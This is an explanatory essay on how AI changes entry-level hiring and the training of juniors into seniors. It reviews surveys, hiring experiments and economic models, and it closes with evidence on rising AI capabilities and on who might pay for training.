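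*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market where firms can fill positions with AI workers. With ε at 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, and about 22 fewer people had jobs. Reduced hiring accounted for 13 of the lost jobs and layoffs for about nine. With ε at 4, unemployment rose by only 0.7 points, because firms grew enough to add AI workers without replacing people. But an elasticity of 4 is higher than any of the estimates above.

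AI's effect on wages and employment depends on which tasks it takes over, as well as how many. Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks after 1980. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson) reports that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%, whereas inventory clerks' wages fell by 13% while their employment rose by 175%.

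Accounting software did the simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left clerks with problems that fewer people could solve. The remaining clerks were more skilled and earned more. In stockrooms, computers and scanners did the harder tasks, such as working out prices, and left people to count and stock goods. Many more people could do that, so employment grew and pay fell.

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson test this idea on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. They score the expertise each task requires by how specialized the words in its official description are. When an occupation's average expertise rose by 0.1 standard deviations over a decade, its employment fell by about 5% relative to other occupations, and its pay rose by nearly 2%. Separately, a 10% increase in the number of tasks was associated with about 14% more employment. An occupation that loses its simple tasks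 can therefore shrink both because there is less to do and because fewer people can do the rest.

Autor and Thompson's model assumes elastic demand (ε > 1). In the model, raising the expertise a job requires reduces employment because fewer people qualify, not because customers have bought all they want. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that limited customer demand is a plausible alternative explanation for the decline in accounting clerks.

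Training more juniors to do the harder work that AI leaves behind would raise employment if too few are good enough for it now, but not if clients don't want more of that work. A shortage of qualified juniors should push up their pay, as it did for accounting clerks, but starting salaries in the ADP records show no obvious relationship with AI exposure. That looks more like weak demand than a shortage, although pay may take longer than a few years to adjust.

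The same task can also be simple for one worker and require expertise from another. Autor and Thompson's example is basic coding, which is routine for a senior software engineer but a specialized skill for a junior developer. AI that writes basic code can let the senior engineer concentrate on harder problems while making the junior developer's main skill much less valuable.

### A choice between AI and a junior

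In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms between June and August 2026, asking whether they would use AI instead of hiring a junior. Roughly half the firms were in manufacturing and half in information industries, which include software, media and tax advice. The typical firm had 38 employees. Two-thirds of the managers used AI at least several times a week.

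They wanted to distinguish between four ways in which AI might change the demand for juniors.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | Each junior produces more, so firms need fewer of them | Lower demand for juniors whether their tasks are simple or complex |
| Task substitution | AI does the simple tasks that juniors usually do | Lower demand mainly where the tasks are simple |
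| "Seniorisation" | Firms give juniors work that once went to experienced staff | Higher demand for juniors who already have senior skills |
| Seniors working with AI | Experienced staff delegate to AI instead of to juniors | More human checking of complex work, and higher demand for seniors |

Higher productivity lowers demand in this way only if ε is below 1.

Every manager imagined that the firm had a lasting need for more capacity. A randomly chosen half read that the work consisted of standardized entry-level tasks, such as maintaining data or answering recurring enquiries. The other half read that it consisted of entry-level tasks requiring judgment, such as interpreting information or preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring an entry-level employee, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

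The average was 3.2 for the standardized tasks. After adjusting for differences between the firms, it was 0.54 points lower for the complex ones. Managers rated the importance of having a person check AI's work at 4.3 out of 5 for the standardized tasks and slightly higher, by 0.15 points, for the complex ones.

Task substitution fits these results well, since managers' willingness to replace a junior with AI depended on the junior's tasks. But the experiment can't rule out the productivity mechanism, because the managers chose between AI and a junior, and Rost and Stephany didn't ask how many juniors a firm would need if all of them used AI. Managers also couldn't choose to hire an experienced worker, which some of those who rejected AI for complex work might have preferred.

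Before the managers read the scenario, almost two-thirds said they expected AI to have no effect on their hiring over the next two years. For entry-level workers, 31% expected to hire fewer and 5.5% expected to hire more. For experienced workers, those shares were 25% and 10%. On average, managers expected cuts at both levels, with somewhat larger ones for juniors, whereas Rost and Stephany had predicted that AI would increase demand for experienced workers. Among information firms with at least 100 employees, 43% expected to hire fewer juniors.

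Firms' expectations also varied with their revenue. Among firms whose revenue was falling and expected to keep falling, 42% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of firms with more mixed results. Managers in struggling firms may be attributing to AI some cuts they would have made anyway. Among growing firms, 11% expected AI to increase junior hiring, compared with 4.5% of firms with mixed results, but growing firms were also more likely to expect AI to reduce it. Growth alone doesn't seem to make firms want more juniors.

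These are managers' expectations, and they give only the direction of change, so a few firms that each hire many more juniors could outweigh a larger number that each hire one fewer. The sample includes only about 12% of the firms that Rost and Stephany contacted, and large firms are overrepresented compared with the German economy. Rost and Stephany also cite other German research that attributes most of the recent weakness in young people's employment to the recession.

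### AI skills on a CV

Even if firms don't hire more juniors, training could help a particular junior get a job. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026) showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States. For each pair, they chose which candidate to interview for a job as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer. They made 22,195 choices in total in August and September 2025.

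Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. Among candidates with no disadvantage in age or education, those with AI certificates from universities or companies had a chance of just over 60%, compared with 50% if recruiters had been indifferent to AI skills. Candidates who said they had the skills but listed no certificate did almost as well.

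The effect was largest for software engineers, who reached 72% with a LinkedIn certificate, and smallest for graphic designers. Recruiters who often used AI favoured these candidates more. For office assistants without a degree, a university certificate in AI raised the chance of an interview by up to 25 percentage points.

The recruiters always had to pick one of the two candidates, so the experiment shows who would get an interview, not how many people firms would hire. If both candidates had listed the same AI skills, neither would have gained an advantage from them.

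The candidates weren't beginners either. The younger ones were about 32, and those applying for office jobs had three to five years' experience. AI skills also helped candidates of about 60 compete with younger ones. A 60-year-old software engineer without AI skills had a 38% chance of being chosen over a 32-year-old, and an AI certificate from a university or company raised that to nearly 50%. A junior who learns to use AI may therefore compete with older applicants who have the same skill and far more experience.

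### Hiring plans and redesigned jobs

Employers' public statements are often more optimistic than their hiring records. Nearly nine in ten of the 400 American chief executives in a KPMG survey expected to hire more workers despite AI, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 9 In 10 CEOs Expect To Hire More Workers Despite AI* (2026). But that figure covers workers in general, not juniors. The German managers were much gloomier, partly because Rost and Stephany asked them about the effect of AI, not about total hiring.

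Human Resources Director's *Early-career hiring remains fundamental despite AI threat* (2026) reports that most firms plan to continue hiring for entry-level jobs. These firms could still hire fewer juniors, as a law firm would if it cut its intake from 100 graduates to 50. Actual hiring of juniors has fallen, both at large American law firms and in the ADP records.

*AI Is Reshaping The Entry-Level Job Market* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that some employers are hiring fewer juniors, while others are redesigning junior jobs around more complex work. The German experiment gives some reason to think that redesign could protect these jobs, because managers were less willing to use AI for work that needed judgment. But the first-year consultants' results on BCG's brand problem suggest that juniors are weakest at that kind of work. Redesigned jobs may therefore require more teaching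 and supervision at the start, which would raise the cost of training in Becker's equation.

Firms can avoid some of that cost by hiring experienced workers. Rost and Stephany cite Westby and colleagues, who found that advertisements for junior software jobs fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release. The remaining junior advertisements asked for more experience and better problem-solving and communication skills. The jobs may have become harder, but firms can also ask for more when they have plenty of applicants. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little sign that American firms adopting AI had given juniors the tasks that seniors usually do.

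If an entry-level job requires two years' experience, some other employer has to provide those two years. One firm can save money this way, but if every firm does it, graduates have nowhere to get that experience.

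## Economic models of how juniors become seniors

If graduates cannot get their first two years of experience, employers will eventually run short of workers with ten years. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who enter an occupation become senior. If only 81 enter, in line with the 19% shortfall in the ADP payroll records, the occupation still gets 30 seniors as long as 37% of entrants reach that level (30/81 ≈ 0.37).

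The true target could be lower or higher. Employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen by 11% in absolute terms. If the number of entrants fell by the same share, from 100 to 89, the rate would have to rise only to 34%. But young workers leave their jobs less often than they used to, so the number who enter each year has probably fallen by more than the number employed, which would require a higher rate.

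The reason the other 70 did not become seniors also matters. If they were good enough but the firm had no senior jobs for them, it can simply promote more of them. If they never learned to work unsupervised, the training has to improve. None of the trials of AI-assisted training followed people long enough to count promotions.

### How long a shortage takes to appear

Suppose 30 of every 100 juniors become senior, after ten years, and then work for another 25. With 100 entrants a year, the occupation has 750 seniors. If entry falls to 81 a year and nothing else changes, the number of seniors stays at 750 for ten years. It then drops by about six a year, to 693 after 20 years and 608 after 35. If employers wait for the shortage before hiring more juniors, those juniors will take another ten years to become senior.

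If faster learning let juniors become senior after eight years instead of ten, each would spend 27 years as a senior instead of 25. The occupation would end up with 656 seniors, an eighth below the original 750 instead of almost a fifth. People already in their ninth and tenth years would also qualify at once, raising the number of seniors to 810. The total would then take more than 18 years to fall below 750.

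Juniors would have to qualify in about four years to close the gap entirely. Customer-support workers with AI were as fast after two months as those without it were after eight to ten, but no trial has found a similar speedup in developing legal judgment.

This arithmetic takes the number of entrants as given. Economists have built several models of why firms train juniors and how AI changes that, and the models differ on what goes wrong.

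### Paying for training with work

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) models how a firm can profit from training a worker who can't pay for it in advance and could leave with what she has learned. A law firm, for example, first teaches a new associate a little for free so that she can start producing. After that, the firm keeps what she produces and teaches her more in return. She stays because what she has yet to learn is worth more to her than leaving. Once she has learned everything the firm can teach her, she keeps what she earns.

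If the firm teaches a junior worker quickly, she finishes soon and leaves, but if it teaches her slowly, she produces little in the meantime. The published version of *Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) shows that the firm does best if it starts by teaching her just enough to produce 1/e, or about 37%, of what a fully trained expert produces.

A simple version of the model shows where e comes from. Let H be an expert's yearly output, r the interest rate and T the length of training in years. At any time t, the associate could leave and produce X(t) a year from then on, or stay until T and then produce H. She is just willing to stay if:

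X(t) = H × e^(−r(T − t))

This means that her output grows at the rate r, starting from H × e^(−rT). Because it grows as fast as the firm discounts the future, every year of her work has the same value in today's money. The whole training period is therefore worth:

T × H × e^(−rT)

Longer training gives the firm more years of work from the junior but lowers the level at which she starts. The firm gets the most in total when training lasts T = 1/r years, where r is the interest rate, and she then starts at H/e. At an interest rate of 10%, training lasts ten years.

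A junior who can't outperform AI adds no value, so the firm must teach her more before she earns it anything. But AI also makes fully trained workers more productive. *Training in the Age of AI* combines these effects in the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained worker using AI divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is certain to be at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI.

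The threshold probably follows from the earlier rule. The firm wants to start the associate at H/e, which works only if H/e is above the level AI can reach alone. Equivalently, H divided by AI's level must exceed e.

Suppose a finished lawyer using AI produces $300,000 of work a year, and a novice who can just beat AI produces $100,000. The ratio is 300/100 = 3.0, which passes. If AI then improves and the figures rise to $310,000 and $120,000, the ratio drops to 310/120 = 2.58, which fails. The table adds two more invented cases and applies the formula above, with AI's level as a minimum and an interest rate of 10%.

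| Case | Expert's yearly output | Novice who just beats AI | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the firm today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $250,000 | No minimum | – | 10 years | $0.92 million |
| Passes | $300,000 | $100,000 | 3.0 | 10 years | $1.10 million |
| Just fails | $310,000 | $120,000 | 2.58 | 9.5 years | $1.14 million |
| Fails badly | $310,000 | $250,000 | 1.24 | 2.2 years | $0.54 million |

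In the case that just fails, the firm collects more than it did before AI. It has to start the associate at $120,000 instead of the $114,000 it would prefer, which costs it almost nothing. The guarantee no longer holds when the ratio is below e, but training becomes unprofitable only when AI alone produces almost as much as an expert. In the last case, a firm that spends $600,000 on recruiting and supporting each junior would stop hiring them, even though each expert it trained would produce $60,000 a year more than AI alone.

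In Garicano and Rayo's model, the firm could teach the associate everything at once but holds back so that she stays. An AI tool that helps her learn faster is therefore of little use to the firm, and it may harm the firm if she can learn from the tool what the firm used to sell her. In reality, nobody can learn to run a case in a day, so faster learning should be worth more than it is in the model. But a firm that worries about associates leaving may not want them to learn as fast as the tool allows.

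Training workers before they start a job avoids this problem. Rayo tells Kellogg Insight that universities could teach general principles that let graduates direct AI and judge its output, so that they start work with skills above the software's level.

### Learning from the best

Garicano and Rayo study one firm and one junior. Ide models a whole economy, where some juniors get better teachers than others. Each person works first as a novice and then as an expert, and a novice becomes as skilled as the expert she worked for.

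If there are as many novices as experts, and each expert who takes on novices needs four of them to do the routine work, then the best quarter of experts train all the novices. In the model, skills improve from one generation to the next because each generation learns only from the best experts of the one before.

Now suppose machines take over some of the routine work and each expert needs only three novices. The best quarter of experts train three-quarters of the novices, and the rest learn from experts who weren't good enough to attract any before. Everyone still has a job, and output rises at first because machines do the routine tasks better and more experts are producing. But a quarter of the next generation has learned from weaker teachers, which can slow growth.

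A novice who loses her place with a top expert would pay to keep it, because it would raise her lifetime earnings. But she has only her labour to offer, which automation has made less valuable, and Ide assumes that her wage can't fall below zero. The top experts therefore ignore her loss when they replace her.

The wage limit is the weakest part of the argument when applied to large law firms, which could cut new lawyers' pay a long way before reaching zero. Ide would answer that juniors also work very long hours in return for their training, and that those hours have a limit too. Even so, if the best junior positions were worth as much to juniors as the model implies, firms could offer more of them at lower salaries, but there is little sign of that in the payroll records.

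In the September 2025 version of the paper, Ide estimated that automating entry-level work could lower long-run growth in American output per person by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year, depending on how much of the work AI takes over. After 25 years, output would be about 1 to 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. Ide described these as back-of-the-envelope calculations, and they depend on the assumption that growth comes from juniors copying the people they work for.

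AI could also have the opposite effect. If it reduces the time an expert needs to supervise each piece of work, the best experts can take on more novices, and good practice spreads faster. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, perhaps because AI has saved experts little time so far or because there is a limit to how many people anyone can pay attention to. Software like the European call centre's might raise that limit, although each trainer there still had only one team.

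### Skills that no single firm counts

For Afrouzi and colleagues, what matters is how many tasks are left for juniors to learn from. A worker's skill grows in proportion to the number of tasks people still do:

learning rate = δ × (all tasks in the occupation − tasks that AI does)

The constant δ is the speed at which people learn from each task. If a law firm has 100 kinds of task and AI takes over 40, juniors can learn from the remaining 60. If senior lawyers also use AI to develop 30 new services, such as advising clients on contracts for AI systems, juniors have 90 kinds of task to learn from.

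In the April 2026 version of the paper, the same technology can lead to two outcomes. In the better one, juniors learn quickly and expect well-paid senior jobs, so they accept low wages. This gives firms less reason to automate juniors' tasks, which leaves juniors plenty to learn from. In the worse one, juniors learn little, so they have less reason to accept low pay. Firms then automate more of their work, and juniors learn even less.

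Output and workers' lifetime welfare are higher in the better outcome, but firms' profits are about the same in both. Employers therefore have little reason to help an industry move out of the worse one.

A single firm could do little about this. If 50 similar law firms hire from the same pool of lawyers, a firm that leaves lease review to juniors bears the whole cost, while the other 49 eventually get most of the benefit. Associates could change the firm's decision only by collectively accepting lower pay, and each would prefer that the others take the cut.

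Firms in this model automate too much of their existing work and invest too little in creating new kinds of work. A general tax on AI would discourage both activities, so it might do more harm than good. Afrouzi and colleagues would instead tax firms' profits from automating existing tasks and subsidize their spending on creating new ones at the same rate. The rate would be highest when an industry is closest to losing its learning altogether.

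This would be hard to administer because a law firm can use the same AI subscription to summarize leases and to design a new service. The firm would have a strong incentive to classify all of that use as new work.

Afrouzi and colleagues revised their results in slides from the summer of 2026. In the new version, the outcome an industry reaches depends on how much skill its workers start with, and the change from one outcome to the other is slow. Losing a generation of skilled people could therefore push an industry towards the worse outcome even if AI got no cheaper.

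The slides also weaken the case for intervention. If AI becomes cheap enough, a planner who takes every worker's learning into account would still automate all the junior tasks and let the learning stop. Market outcomes are inefficient only when the price of AI is in an intermediate range.

In *The AI Skill Trap*, Cai (2026) adds a different harm that nobody takes into account. AI learns from records of what workers did, so workers who rely on it too much make those records less useful for everyone. There was a similar worry about the customer-support tool. Correcting for this harm reduces the use of AI in Cai's model but doesn't remove the trap.

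### A hiring freeze that ends

Junior hiring could also recover without any policy. *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that divides a fixed number of tasks between juniors and more productive seniors.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 tasks to do each month. Its 40 seniors do ten each, and its 100 juniors do six each. AI then makes everyone 25% more productive. The seniors now do 500 tasks, which leaves 500 for juniors, who can do 7.5 each, so the firm needs only 67 juniors. The number of juniors falls by a third because the firm keeps all its seniors.

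But as seniors retire, the firm needs juniors again. In the long run, it has 32 seniors and 80 juniors, the same ratio of 2.5 juniors per senior as before. If the initial change is large enough, hiring can swing back and forth, as the freeze leads to a shortage of seniors, then a burst of junior hiring, and later too many seniors. People who graduate during the freeze become a lost cohort, while later graduates benefit from the shortage.

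The result is different if AI makes juniors learn faster. Friebel and colleagues' equation for the supply of seniors implies that, in the long run:

juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave / (share of juniors who stay × share who qualify)

If 10% of seniors leave each year, 80% of juniors stay and 5% of those who stay qualify as seniors, a firm needs 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.05) = 2.5 juniors for every senior to replace those who leave. If better training doubles the share who qualify to 10%, it needs only 1.25.

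Effective AI-assisted training would therefore protect the supply of seniors while permanently reducing the number of juniors relative to them. The law firm that hires 50 graduates instead of 100 and still ends up with 20 experienced lawyers would be an example. The model may understate hiring because it assumes a fixed number of tasks, whereas a firm with more seniors could win more work and hire more people at both levels. But where demand is inelastic, better training could reduce junior hiring for two reasons, because each junior produces more and the firm needs fewer of them to replace its seniors.

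### Graduates who choose another career

*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) focuses on juniors' decisions, while the other models focus on firms' decisions. When AI does some junior tasks, it lowers junior pay and raises senior pay, because each senior now has more low-cost help. A career that pays badly at first and well later is less attractive to someone who wants the money now.

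In one version of their formulas, workers earn 0.40 as juniors in the first half of their careers and 0.60 as seniors in the second. If automation becomes 10% cheaper than juniors, junior pay falls to 0.36 and senior pay rises to about 0.64. The total is almost unchanged, but if the second half starts 20 years after the first and the interest rate is 3%, the career is worth about 2% less to someone choosing it today. Some people will instead choose a job that needs no experience, so the industry will later have fewer seniors.

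If automation costs a quarter of what juniors used to cost, junior pay falls to 0.10, but senior pay rises to 1.51 and the career is worth 28% more. In this model, AI therefore does damage if it is only slightly useful but makes everybody better off if it is very useful.

Output falls even when firms and workers respond sensibly to the wages they see and lending is perfect. Any policy that prevented this fall would hurt somebody, most obviously today's seniors, who get the higher senior pay without having lived through the lower junior pay.

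Asriyan and colleagues used US Census data to test the idea for robots and ordinary software. Employment fell more in industries where automation was concentrated in junior tasks than in those where it was concentrated in senior tasks. This fits the model, but a fall in firms' demand for juniors would produce much the same result. Generative AI hasn't yet produced the pay pattern the model depends on, at least in the ADP records.

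### Will firms still need seniors?

The predictions of these models are worrying because fully trained people can do valuable things that AI can't. If that stops being true, a shortage of seniors will matter much less.

Recent results give some reason to doubt it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) estimates the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. For software tasks, the figure was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached 27 hours for the best public models and was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would pass a full working year of 2,000 hours in less than two years, when a graduate who started work today would still be a junior.

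Choosing which experiment to run takes a lot of judgment, which isn't necessarily true of long tasks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to do and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each problem, and this measure of efficiency had been doubling about every three months. People expected seniors to keep this kind of research.

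The evidence on the other side comes mostly from people who use AI. Claude Code users who knew their subject succeeded more often than novices, and senior patent lawyers learned from their AI tool while juniors on average did not. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's gains from AI come largely from people who developed their judgment before it existed, so the gains may shrink as those people retire.

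That reply has three weaknesses. The Claude Code sessions ended in April 2026, before the newest models came out. The difference between intermediates and experts in those sessions was also small, which supports training people for a while but not necessarily for ten years. Finally, Garicano and Rayo's ratio depends on how much experts add to what AI would do alone, which may be little even if experts do better than novices with AI.

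METR's tasks have answers that a computer or an expert can check, and an AI research experiment gives a result within hours or days. But a missed clause in a lease may cause no trouble for years, so AI developers get much less feedback for improving their models on legal work. Senior judgment may therefore lose its value sooner in software than in law, though it would be unwise in either field to assume that it will stay scarce for the 35 years in the cohort example.

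Firms would be unwise to stop training juniors on the assumption that experienced workers won't be needed. Training too many juniors wastes some money, but a firm can correct that by hiring fewer the next year. Training too few takes much longer to correct, because a lawyer needs ten years to gain ten years' experience, unless AI makes learning much faster. Juniors see the risk differently, because they can't get back a decade spent learning something that AI then does for almost nothing.

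### Who should pay for training

The models point to different people, and different evidence would support each of them.

| Model | Evidence that would support it | Who should pay |
|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | Firms stop training first where experts using AI produce little more than AI alone | The junior, out of later earnings, or the government |
| Ide | Graduates move from the best firms to weaker ones, even if their total number holds up | Whoever can lend or give juniors the price of a place with a top expert |
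| Afrouzi and colleagues | Juniors in heavily automated industries gain skill more slowly, even at firms that automate little | Firms that automate existing work, through a tax |
| Friebel and colleagues | Junior hiring recovers as seniors retire | The firm, by hiring steadily through the freeze |
| Asriyan and colleagues | Graduates avoid careers where starting pay falls and senior pay rises | Nobody can without a loss to someone, but today's seniors gain most |

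Researchers already have some of this evidence. Hosseini and Lichtinger found a loss of junior tasks at firms adopting AI, which fits the worse of the two outcomes in Afrouzi and colleagues' model. Ide cites anecdotal reports that some graduates are joining mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them. Résumé data could show whether this is happening widely, because they record where people start their careers and where they go next.

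Gschwendt and Schilter (2026) find in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI* that what they call pipeline erosion explains less than a third of the average reduction in firms' training, though substantially more where firms automate a large share of tasks. If most of the reduction has other causes, paying firms to keep junior jobs would restore only part of the training.

Estimating Garicano and Rayo's ratio would require measuring what experts produce with AI and what AI produces alone on the same tasks. A law firm could give a sample of leases to its senior lawyers, a newly trained associate and the software, then have someone count the clauses each missed without knowing whose work it was. The firm would need to repeat the test with each new model.

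Juniors could pay for their training by working for less for some years after they finish it, as Rayo suggests. This gives the firm longer to recover its costs, but only if it can stop them from leaving, which is the problem the arrangement was meant to solve. A government loan avoids this problem because the junior owes the money wherever she works, but she would then carry the risk that AI makes her skill worthless before she has paid off the loan.

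Governments can also pay employers. In Silicon Continent, Garicano cites Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. The training requirement matters because Sweden's payroll tax cuts, which lowered the cost of all young workers, raised their employment only modestly. A subsidy for wages alone might mostly pay for juniors firms would have hired anyway, and those juniors might spend their time checking AI summaries of leases without learning to read a lease.

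Garicano also suggests that competing firms share the cost of training through an industry-wide scheme. This fits the problem Afrouzi and colleagues describe, since the firms that later hire the trained lawyers would have helped pay for their training. But a firm that stayed out could still recruit those lawyers, so the scheme would probably need a compulsory levy.
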